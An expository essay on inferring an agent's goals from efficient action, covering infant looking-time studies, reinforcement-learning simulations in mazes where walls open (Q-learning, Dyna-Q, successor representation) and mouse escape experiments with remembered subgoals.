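# When assuming efficient action misleads us about a learned agent's goals

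## The removed-obstacle test and the assumption behind it

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. The agent may be a person, a mouse, a robot or a program that steers a figure through a maze. Observers can't see the goal itself, so they usually assume that an agent pursuing a goal takes the most efficient means its situation allows. Psychologists call this efficiency assumption the principle of rational action. If a man walks round a fence and stops at a bus stop, the bus stop looks like his goal and the fence explains the detour. An observer can check this by removing the fence and seeing whether he now walks straight to the bus stop. A changed-constraint test, such as this one, alters what stands between an agent and its supposed goal to see whether its behaviour adjusts.

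The removed-obstacle test can mislead when the agent is learned, meaning its behaviour comes from experience or training. Such an agent may keep taking the detour while still pursuing the goal. It may also drop the detour without pursuing the goal, or without having planned a route. The test originally measured babies' expectations, which helps explain why it can mislead here.

### The 1995 experiment

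The standard version of the test comes from *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995). Twelve-month-olds can't say what they expect, so the experimenters timed how long the infants looked at a screen. Infants look less and less at a repeated event, which psychologists call habituation, and they tend to look longer again when something surprises them.

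In *Teleological Stance*, a thesis that reviews this line of research, Wik (2021) describes an on-screen sequence in which a rectangle stood between a small circle and a large one. The large circle swelled and shrank, and the small one did the same. The small circle moved up to the rectangle, stopped, and went back to its starting point. Then it jumped over the rectangle and continued until it touched the large circle. Gergely (2003) reports in *What should a robot learn from an infant?* that adults who watched this immediately saw the jump as an efficient way to reach the large circle.

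Once the infants had habituated, the experimenters removed the rectangle and showed two test events in random order. In one, the small circle made its old jump, now over empty space. In the other, it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked significantly longer at the old jump, and the straight approach did not revive their interest. If novelty alone had driven their attention, they would have looked longer at the straight approach, because only that path was new to them.

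In the control condition, the rectangle stood behind the small circle during habituation and blocked nothing, but the circle still jumped. These infants then saw the same two test events and looked at them about equally. According to Gergely, jumping over nothing was never an efficient way to reach the large circle, so the infants could not ascribe a goal to the small circle and had no basis for predicting what it would do next.

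In a preprint of the study, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1993) argued that earlier signs of infants reading intentions, such as their use of gestures to get things, had simpler explanations. They removed the rectangle to see whether infants would form an expectation about the most rational action in a new situation.

The finding has held up, though the effect is modest. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, reports it at nine months as well as twelve. Wik pooled 15 papers covering 1,020 infants and found an effect of 0.43 standard deviations across 36 experimental conditions. The effect across 17 control conditions was not distinguishable from zero, which is stronger evidence than a single null result from a small group of babies. A broader meta-analysis by Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently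 guide infant looking behaviour*, covered 76 studies of physical and psychological surprises and found that infants looked about two seconds longer at the unexpected event (0.29 standard deviations). Visual novelty had about as large an effect, but different factors predicted the two effects, so the surprise is probably not just a response to an odd-looking picture. Both analyses found some signs of publication bias, so the true effects may be smaller.

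### Action, goal state and constraints

In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), Csibra and Gergely state the principle of rational action as a relation among the action, the goal state and the constraints of physical reality. A goal state explains an action if, and only if, the observer sees it as "the most justifiable action towards that goal state" that the constraints allow. In the animation, the action is the jump, the goal state is contact with the large circle, and the constraint is a rectangle that the small circle can't pass through.

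Let g be the goal state, c the constraints, and A(g, c) the set of actions that would reach g under c. Under the principle, the predicted action is the most efficient one in A(g, c). Removing the rectangle changes c, which adds the straight path to the set. The straight path is more efficient than the jump, so it becomes the predicted action.

The most efficient action need not be the one that covers the least distance. In a later chapter, *Teleological understanding of actions*, Csibra and Gergely point out that infants also treat a sequence with fewer steps as more efficient, and don't automatically prefer a shorter path if the agent would have to squeeze through a narrow gap to take it.

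Because the principle relates the three elements, an observer who knows two of them can infer the third. In the 1995 experiment, the infants knew the goal and the new constraints, and expected a new action. Csibra describes experiments on the other two inferences.

To see whether infants could infer a goal, he and his colleagues showed twelve-month-olds a large ball following a small one. The small ball slipped through a gap between two barriers. The large ball was too big for the gap and went round, and both left the screen before the large ball could catch the small one. The experimenters then widened the gap. Infants looked longer when the large ball took its old detour than when it followed the small ball through. The experimenters showed another group the previously hidden part of the scene, where the small ball stopped. These infants looked longer when the large ball went past it. The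 infants had apparently worked out that the large ball was chasing the small one.

In the test for constraints, a screen hid the space that a ball jumped over on its way to another ball. When the screen was removed, infants looked longer at an empty space than at an obstacle, although the ball could physically have jumped over empty space. Csibra compares this to seeing someone twist a corkscrew into the neck of a wine bottle. We assume there is a cork in it, because otherwise the action would make no sense.

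Inferring a goal from an action is less secure than predicting an action from a goal. When the goal and constraints are known, one action is usually the most efficient, but the same jump could be the most efficient way to reach any number of places beyond the barrier. *Marr's Threefold Distinction*, a set of lecture notes on this theory, breaks the inference from action to goal into three steps: considering the goals the action might serve, working out how justifiable the action would be as a means to each, and ascribing the goal that scores highest. If the agent pursues its goal badly, that goal will score poorly.

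Csibra and Gergely call this way of explaining behaviour the teleological stance, "teleological" meaning that the explanation refers to an outcome. It requires no claim about the agent's mind: the infant can use the barrier and the large circle as she sees them, without supposing that the small circle wants anything or believes the barrier is solid. The stance has difficulty when someone acts on a false belief, and Csibra and Gergely suggest that children eventually deal with this by ascribing beliefs and desires. The observer still expects the agent to act efficiently, but now in the world as the agent believes it to be.

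### How far the expectation reaches

The 1995 result leaves open whether infants think about cost at all. They might only know that things tend to move in straight lines when nothing is in the way. *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions* (Liu and Spelke, 2017) reports three experiments designed to find out, each with 20 six-month-olds.

In the first experiment, a ball with a face jumped over barriers 3, 5 and 6 units high, always peaking 3.5 units above the barrier. It then cleared a barrier only 1 unit high with either a new low jump of 4.5 units or a familiar high jump of 9.5. A direct path was never available, so a rule about straight lines could not distinguish the two jumps. The infants looked at the high jump for 16.2 seconds on average and at the low one for 11.4.

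The second experiment controlled for the possibility that babies just like high, fast jumps. The barrier was beyond the goal, so the path was clear throughout, and the difference in looking disappeared.

Liu and Spelke's third experiment is the most informative one for goal inference. Infants first watched the ball jump with nothing in its way, then saw it face the low barrier for the first time. Although all their evidence suggested that the agent was inefficient, they still looked longer at the high jump (12.5 seconds against 10.2). Liu and Spelke conclude that infants already expect agents to minimize cost, and apply this expectation to an agent in a new situation even if all its past actions were inefficient. They leave open what the infants count as cost, which might just be the length or indirectness of the path.

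Infants don't expect efficient action from everything that moves. In their review *Psychological reasoning in infancy*, Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) describe six-month-olds watching a box go round an obstacle to a target. If the box sometimes went left and sometimes right, the infants later expected it to take the direct path. If it went the same way every time, they had no particular expectation, as though a fixed route were no sign of an agent making choices. When a humanoid robot followed a fixed route, however, they still expected it to take the direct path later. In *Goal attribution without agency cues*, Csibra, Gergely and colleagues (1999) argue that this kind of reasoning depends on whether the efficiency principle fits the behaviour, whatever kind of object is behaving.

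### From the observer's expectation to the agent's goal

The looking times in all of these studies can show that infants expect agents to act efficiently, but not whether agents do. The small circle had no goal, since it was a drawing whose path the experimenters had chosen. Csibra and Gergely themselves note that infants sometimes expect a human to make a physically impossible movement because it looks like the most efficient one.

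An experimenter can also use this procedure to test the agent itself rather than the infant watching it. After a mouse or a trained program has been going round a wall to reach food, the experimenter takes the wall away to find out whether the animal or program was really after the food. This test assumes that an agent pursuing a goal will re-optimise, that is, switch to the best route after the situation has changed. The infant studies never had to defend that premise. Csibra and Gergely's chapter similarly says that if the environment changes and the goal does not, one can predict that the agent will adjust and choose the more efficient action. If that prediction is wrong, an observer trying to anticipate what happens next is only briefly surprised, but an experimenter testing whether the agent has a goal reaches the wrong verdict.

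In an early objection to the 1995 paper, *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, Premack and Premack (1997) accepted that the infants had ascribed a goal to the circle but denied that rationality was involved. They argued that taking the shortest path is evidence of motor competence. If only rational agents can be credited with intentions, then "there can be no non-rational intentional objects", which they thought absurd. They asked readers to imagine a ball that jumps higher than it needs to, or a little man who cleans his glasses as he walks and doesn't look where he is going, though he may well have a destination.

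Their target was a theory about infants, but the objection seems to me stronger against the test of an agent. Under "if, and only if", an agent that acts inefficiently counts as having no goal, however hard it is pursuing something, while anything whose movements happen to fit counts as having one, including a circle on a screen.

### Why a learned agent might not re-optimise

A policy maps what an agent observes to what it does. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) that scores the results, and adjusts its policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The resulting policy works in the situations the program trained on. If a wall always stood in the same place during training, the program may never have had a chance to learn what to do without it, and some simulated learners do keep taking the detour after a wall opens.

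Animals and people have similar ways of acting without recomputing. A habit is a stored response that a situation triggers. Psychologists strictly reserve the word for a response that no longer depends on the value of its outcome, which takes a separate test to establish. In the everyday sense, a habit can still serve a goal well. A heuristic is a simple rule that usually works without comparing whole routes, such as keeping one hand on the wall of a maze.

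Bounded rationality is the general term for choosing under limits on search, memory, time or learning. Under such limits, keeping an old detour can be sensible because finding a better route may take more effort than the detour itself. Attributing beliefs to the agent doesn't fix the test either, because someone following a habit may know that the obstacle has gone.

An observer might ascribe goal pursuit or route planning to an agent. Goal pursuit is behaviour that depends on an end state, so that it would change if that state moved or lost its value. Route planning is comparing possible action sequences by their predicted results before acting, and goal pursuit does not require it. Premack and Premack make much the same distinction when they say that an object that turns left to follow its target need not believe anything about turning left, because most such adjustments follow automatically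 from perceiving the change. To test more directly whether infants have ascribed a goal, they propose moving the target and seeing whether the infants are surprised when the object fails to follow. When applied to the agent itself, moving the target tests whether its behaviour depends on an end state, while removing a barrier tests both that dependence and the agent's ability to find a better route.

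### Four outcomes

Passing the test means dropping the detour, and failing it means keeping the detour. Either result can be right or wrong about the agent:

| | The agent has what the observer ascribes | The agent lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Correct ascription | False positive |
| Fails | False negative | Correct denial |

The test gives a false negative when an agent fails it despite pursuing the goal. Suppose a woman walks to her office round a building site, and keeps taking the long way for weeks after the builders have cleared the pavement. An observer relying on the efficiency assumption would conclude that she isn't going to the office. But she would go to the new office if the firm moved across town, and would stop coming if she lost her job, so she is pursuing a goal by an outdated route.

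The test gives a false positive when an agent passes it but lacks what the observer ascribed to it, so we have to specify what that was. For example, a stream bends around a fallen log and runs straight once the log is removed. The stream passes the test without pursuing a goal, because the water follows the slope beneath it and would do so wherever the sea was.

The error about route planning is subtler. Suppose a tourist walks to a cathedral by keeping its spire in front of him and turning aside only when a wall blocks his way. If the wall is removed, he walks straight on. He is certainly trying to reach the cathedral, but it would be a mistake to infer from his new path that he compared the routes and chose the shorter one, because he was only following the spire.

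## Simulated learners in mazes where a wall opens

Programmers know exactly what a simulated learner stores and how it chooses, so simulations can show why an agent keeps taking a detour it no longer needs. A model-free learner stores how valuable each action has been. A model-based learner stores how the maze works and computes routes from that. A learner with a successor representation stores a prediction of which states will follow from each state under its current policy (in a maze, a state is usually a location). *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) reviews these methods and describes a trade-off between them, which is that stored answers are quick to look up but answer only some questions. Any of these learners can keep walking around a wall that is no longer there, though for different reasons.

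### A detour worth 0.81

Suppose a program starts each trial at square A. The goal is the next square, but a wall stands between them. The shortest open route goes through two other squares, B and C, and reaches the goal on the third step. The program gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and nothing before that. Like most reinforcement learners, it discounts later rewards, here by a factor of 0.9 for each step of delay.

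Starting the detour is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81, since the reward comes two steps after the first. Stepping into the wall wastes a move and leaves the program at A with the whole detour still to do, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

A model-free learner arrives at these numbers by trial and error. In Q-learning, the standard method of this kind, the program keeps one estimate for each action in each state and corrects it after every step:

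new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + 0.9 × best estimate in the next state − old estimate)

The learning rate, α, sets how far each experience moves the estimate. To choose an action, the program looks up the estimates for its current square. If it is purely greedy, it takes the action with the highest estimate. After enough practice, the program's estimates are 0.81 for the detour and 0.729 for the step into the wall.

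When the wall opens, the direct step's true value becomes 1, but the learner's stored estimate remains 0.729 because taking the detour doesn't update it. A purely greedy learner never tries the direct step, so it takes the detour forever.

Most learners sometimes pick an action at random to learn about the alternatives. Suppose the program tries the direct step on 5% of its visits to A and has a learning rate of 0.1. Each try moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 1, so it rises from 0.729 to 0.756, 0.780, 0.802 and then 0.822. It passes 0.81 only on the fourth try, which takes about 80 visits on average.

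These figures depend heavily on the settings. With a learning rate of 0.5, a single try would be enough. A learner that had never bumped into the wall, and so still had an initial estimate of 0 for the direct step, would need 16 tries, or about 320 visits.

During the first 50 visits, an experimenter would most likely see only the detour and an occasional random step. After 200 visits, the program would almost certainly be taking the short route, and the experimenter might credit it with planning, although it has only corrected a stored number.

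Whether the early failure is a false negative depends on how long the program gets to adjust. If the reward moved, the program would at first keep heading for the old spot, and its stored values would fall only after repeated trips without a reward. Its behaviour does depend on the end state, but this shows only over many trials.

In a larger maze the adjustment is slower still. Carvalho and colleagues explain that opening or blocking a route requires only a local change to a model of the maze, but it makes stored values out of date all over the maze, because each value sums up everything that follows. The learner has to correct these values through experience.

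### A map with an out-of-date entry

A model-based learner keeps a record of where each action leads and what reward it brings. For the direct step at A, its record is "back to A, no reward". The learner uses these records to work out the consequences of its options before choosing. It can search forward from its current square or sweep through the whole maze, repeatedly setting each square's value to the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted next-square value that any action there gives.

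After one successful try of the direct step, the learner replaces its record with "goal, reward of 1", recomputes the step's value as 1, and takes the step on its next visit. If it tries the step on 5% of visits, the switch takes about 20 visits on average instead of 80. If it could see the opening from A, it would not need to try the step first.

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) treats the difference between model-based and model-free learners as one of kind rather than speed. Once a model-based learner has discovered a change at the place where it happened, it can choose correctly from anywhere in the maze. A model-free learner generally has to travel from the starting point to the changed spot several times before its choice at the start improves.

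But a model-based learner has to discover that the wall has opened. Until it does, it plans with the old map, so good planning keeps it on the old route.

The standard demonstration uses Dyna-Q, a program built on Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture. After each real step, Dyna-Q makes an ordinary Q-learning update and records what happened in its model. Before moving again, it picks some earlier situations at random, looks up what the model predicts for an action it has tried there, and applies the same update to these imagined steps. In a textbook maze with 47 squares, a version with no imagined steps took about 25 trials to get close to the best performance its random exploration allowed, while a version with 50 imagined steps for every real one took about three.

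In a second textbook maze, the shortcut maze, the best route at first runs round the left end of a barrier. After 3,000 time steps, a gap opens at the right end, which creates a shorter route and leaves the old one open. Dyna-Q never switched to the shortcut in the remaining 3,000 steps. Its model did not include the gap, so the more it planned, the less likely it was to step to the right. Dyna-Q also makes random moves, but it would need a long run of them toward the gap to find the shortcut.

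A companion example, the blocking maze, makes the opposite change. After 1,000 steps, the short route on the right closes and a longer one opens on the left. Dyna-Q wandered behind the barrier for a while without earning any reward, then found the new opening. When a route closes, the program follows its plan, hits the barrier and has to correct its model. When a better route opens, the old plan still works, so the program gets no sign that anything has changed. Removing an obstacle is therefore a harder test for a learner than adding one, even if the learner plans equally well in both cases.

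Dyna-Q+ is a version of the program that did find the shortcut. It keeps count of how many time steps, τ, have passed since it last tried each action in each state. When it plans, it adds a bonus of κ√τ to the reward that the model predicts for that action, where κ is a small constant. An action that the program has neglected for long enough starts to look worth trying, and planning can even produce a long trip across the maze to try it. (Dyna-Q+ also considers actions it has never tried, which Dyna-Q leaves out of its planning.)

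At square A, the gap between the detour and the direct step is 0.81 − 0.729 = 0.081. If κ were 0.01, the bonus would close that gap after about 66 time steps, ignoring the much smaller bonus on the well-used detour. The program would then try the direct step, and a single try would correct its map. But the bonus also makes Dyna-Q+ keep rechecking walls that have not moved.

Dyna-Q pursues a goal and plans, yet it fails the removed-obstacle test, so the test gives a false negative for both. Adding a bonus for neglected actions lets Dyna-Q pass without making it value the goal more or compute routes any better from what it has recorded.

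We could keep the efficiency assumption for Dyna-Q by ascribing a false belief to it, because its model in effect still includes the wall. This doesn't work for the model-free learner, which stores a low value for one action but no record of a wall that could be false.

### Storing which places come next

The successor representation lies between these two methods. To see how it works, let P be a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the learner's current policy. Let r list the reward in each state, and let γ be the discount, 0.9 in the example. The value of a state is the reward there, plus the discounted reward expected one step later, plus the twice-discounted reward expected two steps later, and so on:

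V = r + γPr + γ²P²r + …

As *Reward Bases* shows, moving the brackets separates the rewards from everything else:

V = (I + γP + γ²P² + …)r = Mr

Here I is the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. If we multiply the long sum by (I − γP), every term except I cancels, so

M = (I − γP)^(-1)

M is the successor representation. Each row belongs to a starting state, and each entry says how much time the learner should expect to spend in some other state from there, counting later visits for less. For the detour through B and C, with the trial ending at the goal, M looks like this:

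| Starting from | A | B | C | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the last column gives the values. An action is worth the value of the square it leads to, so starting the detour is worth 0.81 and bumping into the wall is worth 0.729, the same as before. (Carvalho and colleagues start counting one step later, so their M has an extra factor of P in front.)

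The learner can acquire M without storing P. After each move, it takes the row of M for the square it has reached, multiplies it by 0.9, and adds 1 in the column for the square it left. It then shifts the row for the square it left towards the result. This is the model-free method, except that the learner predicts places instead of rewards.

### When the reward moves and when the wall opens

Suppose this learner starts one step further back, at a fork where one branch leads to A and the other leads into a corridor. The corridor's first square is two steps from the goal and so is worth 0.81, while A is worth only 0.729. The learner has practised on both branches and prefers the corridor because of this difference.

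Suppose the learner finds out that the reward has moved from the goal to C. This changes r but not M. Multiplying M by the new r gives A a value of 0.81 and the corridor a value of 0, because the corridor doesn't pass through C. The learner switches to A on its next choice, with no practice on the new route.

Now suppose we put the reward back and open the wall between A and the goal. A is now one step from the goal, so it should be worth 0.9, more than the corridor's 0.81. But r hasn't changed, and the row for A still predicts a three-step detour, so the learner still values A at 0.729 and takes the corridor. It can correct this only by going from A through the opening. Each passage moves the relevant entry a tenth of the remaining distance towards 0.9, so the learner needs seven passages to value A above 0.81.

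A learner already standing at A that could see the direct step now led to the goal would take that step, because the goal's own value is 1. It goes wrong at choices further back, where its stored predictions depend on squares it has not revisited since the wall opened.

Russek and colleagues simulated both kinds of change in mazes based on Edward Tolman's classic rat experiments. For the moved reward, the program first explored at random, then learned where the reward was by being placed there, without travelling to it. When returned to the maze's starting point, it immediately chose the shortest path to the reward. For the changed route, they put a barrier across the path and let the program discover it by repeatedly trying to pass from the adjacent square. When returned to the starting point, the program still headed for the barrier, and they found no settings at which this learner passed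 the test. Their barrier closed a route instead of opening one, but the learner fails in both cases because M goes out of date and only new trips can correct it.

The learner's success with moved rewards is also limited. M describes where the learner goes under its usual policy, so a place it never goes has an entry near 0 and adds almost nothing to the value, whatever the reward there. In another simulation, Russek and colleagues trained the learner to head for one reward, then put a larger one in a corner that its usual route led away from. The learner visited the larger reward and learned about it, but still went for the smaller one when it began from the original start.

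One repair recomputed M from a stored table of single steps before each choice. This fixed the barrier problem but not the larger-reward problem, because the table still reflected the old policy. A second repair replayed remembered steps and updated the predictions as if the program had taken the best action each time. This fixed both problems but required a lot of replay (10,000 remembered steps for the larger reward). With too little replay, the program could again cope only with moved rewards.

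So a successor learner can fail the removed-obstacle test and, on the next trial, pass a test that moves the reward. Its failure is a clearer false negative than that of the model-free learner, which adjusts slowly to both changes. An experimenter who ran only the removed-obstacle test could not tell the two learners apart.

People show some of the same unevenness. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a way to measure it without a maze. Participants learn two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, in which the experimenters have swapped either the rewards or the final images. Participants then choose between the two opening images, which they have not seen since the swap. Either swap reverses which opening image is better, but a successor learner should change its choice only when the rewards are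 swapped.

*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) compared these two kinds of change in people. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, the participants had the same difficulty with changed transitions as the successor learner, which Momennejad and colleagues called a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". This sense of habit is looser than the strict one, since the behaviour still responds to the value of the outcome.

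### Humans, rats and programs in the Tartarus maze

In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) ran a larger experiment that put people, rats and simulated learners through the same changing maze. The Tartarus maze was a floor of square tiles in a 10 × 10 grid. Removing tiles left gaps that nobody could cross, and putting them back created shortcuts. Nine rats ran on a real floor two metres across and half a metre off the ground, and eighteen people walked a virtual version in a headset. The goal was an unmarked tile that stayed in the same place relative to a large black cue on one side. Rats that reached it and waited five seconds got chocolate milk, and people got money.

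All of them first learned to find the goal with every tile in place. They then faced the same 25 layouts in the same order and from the same starting points, with ten trials on each layout and 45 seconds per trial. On each layout, successive starting points required increasingly roundabout routes. Virtual fog hid all but the neighbouring tiles from the human participants, so they had to discover most gaps by walking up to them.

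The researchers ran three programs on the same grid. The model-free program used Q-learning. The model-based program kept a map of which tiles were present, updated it from the tiles next to its position, and searched the map for the shortest route to the goal. The successor program learned M from its own moves and combined it with a reward of 1 at the goal. All three began with the best policy for the complete floor.

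To fit the programs to the participants, the researchers moved each program along the path a particular person or rat had taken. At every step they converted the program's values into probabilities of moving in each available direction, with higher-valued moves more probable, and recorded the probability of the move the participant actually made. For each participant they chose the learning rate and discount that made the full sequence of moves most probable. The comparison therefore depends on thousands of small choices, including wrong turns, and not just on whether a participant reached the goal.

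The successor program gave the best account of both species. In the table, the first two rows are differences in log-likelihood, where a positive number favours the successor program:

| | Humans | Rats |
|---|---|---|
| Successor over model-based | 538 | 225 |
| Successor over model-free | 1,911 | 842 |
| Trials that the successor program explained best | 70% | 60% |

The larger human numbers don't mean that people were closer to the successor program than rats were, since there were twice as many people.

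de Cothi and colleagues then let the fitted programs loose on each layout, 100 times per participant, after training them on that participant's paths through all the earlier layouts. When a gap cut off its learned route, the model-free program tended to stay in the same area and often ran out of time. The successor program made similar mistakes at first but was avoiding dead ends after a few trials. The model-based program reached the goal most often. The successor program's paths were the closest overall to those of both species, but on the first five trials of a new layout people's paths were closer to the model-based program's. Later on, when the routes were longer, they were closer to the successor program's.

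The researchers suggest that people plan when a layout is new, then switch to stored predictions, which take less effort, once they are doing well enough. This order may seem odd, because a planner's map gets better with experience. If the researchers are right, whether a person appears to plan depends partly on when the experimenter observes them.

The model-based program came closest to people's overall success rate, but the successor program predicted their individual moves better. An observer who counted only how often people reached the goal would therefore have picked the wrong program to explain how they chose their moves.

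The winner beat only two other programs, which limits what its success shows. The only planner among the three searched its map perfectly and never forgot a tile, and one with a poor memory or a short horizon might have done better. The model-free program may have done worse because many of the layouts required it to move away from the goal first, and the researchers accept that it might do better in other mazes. They also think that rats may choose some routes for safety or stop to groom, which none of the programs took into account.

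The main limitation for the removed-obstacle test is that a new layout could close some routes and open others at the same time. The fits describe how people and rats respond to both changes together, and they are bound to notice a closed route. Experimenters have isolated the harder case, noticing a newly opened route, by removing a single wall beside a familiar detour, both with escaping mice and with simulated learners in the same arena.

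## Mice that run to the edge of a wall that is gone

Frightened mice suit the removed-obstacle test because we have good evidence about what they are trying to reach. In *Rapid Spatial Learning Controls Instinctive Defensive Behavior in Mice*, Vale, Evans and Branco (2017) found that mice in the open always fled from a threatening sound, but mice already in a shelter fled only 6% of the time. The sound was almost as loud inside the shelter, so the mice were running to reach safety, not simply reacting to noise.

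*Mice learn multi-step routes by memorizing subgoal locations* (Shamash, Olesen and colleagues, 2021) describes a later experiment from the same laboratory. A wall 50 cm long stood between the mouse and its shelter, across the middle of a round platform 92 cm in diameter. At first, frightened mice ran towards the shelter and used their senses to get round the wall. Within 20 minutes they had begun to run directly to one end of the wall and then to the shelter. After the researchers removed the wall, the mice still ran to where its end had been.

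Before it next had to flee, each mouse had gone back to where the wall used to stand, so it had a chance to notice the change. Shamash and colleagues found no sign that runs to the old edge became rarer with repeated escapes or with time. They call the remembered place a subgoal, meaning a location the animal aims for on the way to its goal.

*Navigating to safety by memorising subgoals* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2021) reports that mice also ran to an edge that no longer existed when the researchers had trained them to fetch condensed milk at the sound of a tone. This suggests that the behaviour isn't just due to panic, which might leave an animal that thinks it is about to be eaten little time to work out a better route.

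### Scoring an escape

Shamash, Lee and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process* to find out how mice learn the subgoal. Eight mice explored the platform for 20 minutes. When a mouse next entered the shelter, the experimenter quickly replaced the panel that held the wall with a flat one. The mouse then wandered freely until it reached a threat zone on the far side of the platform, where a loud crash sent it running.

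Mice rarely run in perfectly straight lines, so the researchers needed a rule for deciding where each one was heading. They drew one line from the start of the escape to the shelter and another to the old end of the wall. They then measured the mouse's position when it was 10 cm short of where the wall had been. If s is its distance from the shelter line, e its distance from the edge line, and d the distance between the two lines, then

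score = |s − e + d| / 2d

A mouse on the shelter line has s = 0 and e = d, so it scores 0. A mouse on the edge line scores 1. If the lines are 20 cm apart and a mouse is 13 cm from the shelter line and 7 cm from the edge line, its score is (13 − 7 + 20) / 40 = 0.65.

Escapes that scored above 0.65 counted as runs to the edge, and the rest counted as runs to the shelter. Shamash and Branco (2022) explain in *Protocol to Study Spatial Subgoal Learning Using Escape Behavior in Mice* that 95% of escapes scored below this cut-off in an arena with no wall. The cut-off therefore allows for the normal variation in how mice run home. It is also fairly strict, since a mouse that scores 0.53 is aiming slightly closer to the old edge than to the shelter but still counts as running to the shelter.

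Once the wall was gone, 42% of the 26 escapes on the left side of the platform headed for where the wall's left end had been. This was significantly more than in a comparison group that had explored the platform without a wall in that session. The 26 escapes came from only eight mice, so they were not independent, but the statistical test accounted for this by shuffling whole mice between the groups rather than single escapes.

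The other 58% of escapes counted as direct, so an experimenter who frightened one of these mice only once might have seen it pass or fail. The mice that failed were still trying to reach the shelter, and every escape the researchers plotted ended there, so these failures are false negatives for goal pursuit.

### Interrupting the practice runs

Even without a threat, mice exploring the platform sometimes dash from the far side to the end of the wall. Mice in the 2023 study typically made one or two of these practice runs in 20 minutes. The earlier study found that mice that made such runs were more likely to use the edge as a subgoal later, but this could have been because bolder or more observant mice did both.

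To find out whether the runs caused the learning, Shamash and colleagues stopped mice from completing them. They used a virus to make some neurons in the premotor cortex, a brain area involved in movement, respond to light, and implanted an optical fibre above them. Two seconds of flashing laser light made a mouse slow down, stop and turn left. A computer tracked each mouse and switched on the laser whenever the mouse crossed an invisible line on its way from the threat area to the left end of the wall. The mice could still reach that end by other routes, and they explored the wall and the rest of the platform as much as the other mice did.

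The researchers then ran three more groups to rule out other effects of the laser:

| Runs that the laser interrupted | Escapes | Share heading for the old edge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 42% |
| From the threat area to the edge | 23 | 13% |
| From the threat area to the edge, after two free crossings | 23 | 65% |
| From the edge to the shelter | 23 | 55% |
| To the edge from the threat zone, but not from beside it | 19 | 63% |

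The 13% was indistinguishable from the rate in the comparison group that had explored without a wall. The laser does not seem to have simply taught these mice to avoid the edge, because mice that got two free crossings before the same treatment still ran to the edge later. The laser also did not make the platform unpleasant in general, since mice in a separate test did not avoid a chamber where they had received it.

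Each group had only eight mice, and the difference between 42% and 13% would not be very convincing on its own (p = 0.03 in a one-tailed test). The case is stronger because all three control groups had high rates.

Both groups of mice were fleeing to the same shelter. Once the wall was gone, the mice whose practice runs had been interrupted mostly took the direct route, because they had not learned the detour that the others kept repeating. An observer who assumes that agents act efficiently would credit the mice that ran directly with a goal and doubt that the others had one.

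### Where the mouse starts

The result also depends on where the mouse is when it hears the sound. When the researchers triggered escapes from just in front of the wall's old position, closer to the shelter, mice ran straight to the shelter. These mice had explored with the wall in the same way, so an experimenter could reach a different conclusion about similar mice by moving the threat zone.

To find out what set the boundary, the researchers pooled 207 escapes from 40 sessions, leaving out the group whose practice runs they had blocked. Mice were more likely to head for the old edge when they started further from the wall's position or further to either side of the platform's midline. The two distances together predicted the choice better than either alone. Starting close to where one of its own practice runs had begun made no detectable difference to a mouse's choice.

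The last row of the table supports the same conclusion. Those mice could practise only from the area beside the threat zone, but they later ran to the edge from inside the zone, so they had not just learned to repeat a run from where they had practised it.

### The same wall in simulation

Shamash and colleagues then tried to reproduce the mice's behaviour with simulated learners on a 13 × 13 grid. Each learner first explored the grid, moving mostly at random, with a wall and a rewarded shelter in place. The researchers added ready-made practice runs to imitate the mice, then removed the wall. Each learner wandered at random from the shelter to the threat zone, then used what it had learned to get back. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each type of learner.

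The Q-learning and successor-representation programs both kept going around where the wall had been, because one short exploration had not given them enough experience to correct their stored values or predictions.

The researchers also tested two model-based programs. Both used the same search method to compute the shortest route on their current map, and differed only in how they updated it. The immediate version changed its map to match its latest observation, so once it had walked through the place where the wall used to be, it marked that link between squares as open. It took the direct route 94% of the time.

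The gradual version remembered up to 15 past attempts to move between each pair of neighbouring squares, and treated the link between them as open only if most of those attempts had succeeded. If it had bumped into the wall 15 times at one spot, it would need to get through eight times before its map showed an opening there. A single wander was not enough, so it kept taking the detour.

Dyna-Q kept its detour because it never found the new gap. The gradual planner could walk through the gap and still plan a route around it. This is not necessarily a fault, since a robot with an unreliable sensor is better off not redrawing its map after every surprising reading.

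A mouse that keeps running to the old edge is therefore not behaving like a planner that updates its map immediately, but it could be planning with a map that updates slowly. The removed-obstacle test can't distinguish a mouse with a slow-updating map from one that looks up a stored value, because both take the same path.

The simulations explain the mice's pattern of behaviour better than their speed of learning. Mice needed only one or two practice runs, while the Q-learning and successor programs needed tens. The researchers say they avoided naming any single program as the match because they did not compare many settings for each one.

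### Exploring without a shelter

Another experiment from the 2021 study makes the gradual planner a less likely explanation. Mice explored the platform with the wall in place but no shelter. When they later had a shelter and no wall, they ran straight to the shelter. The researchers gave the simulated learners the same experience:

| | Explored with wall and shelter | Explored with wall only |
|---|---|---|
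| Q-learning | Kept the detour | Never reached the shelter |
| Successor representation | Kept the detour | Took the detour (100%) |
| Gradual model-based | Kept the detour | Took the detour (93%) |
| Immediate model-based | Went direct (94%) | Went direct (92%) |
| Mice | Often kept the detour | Went direct |

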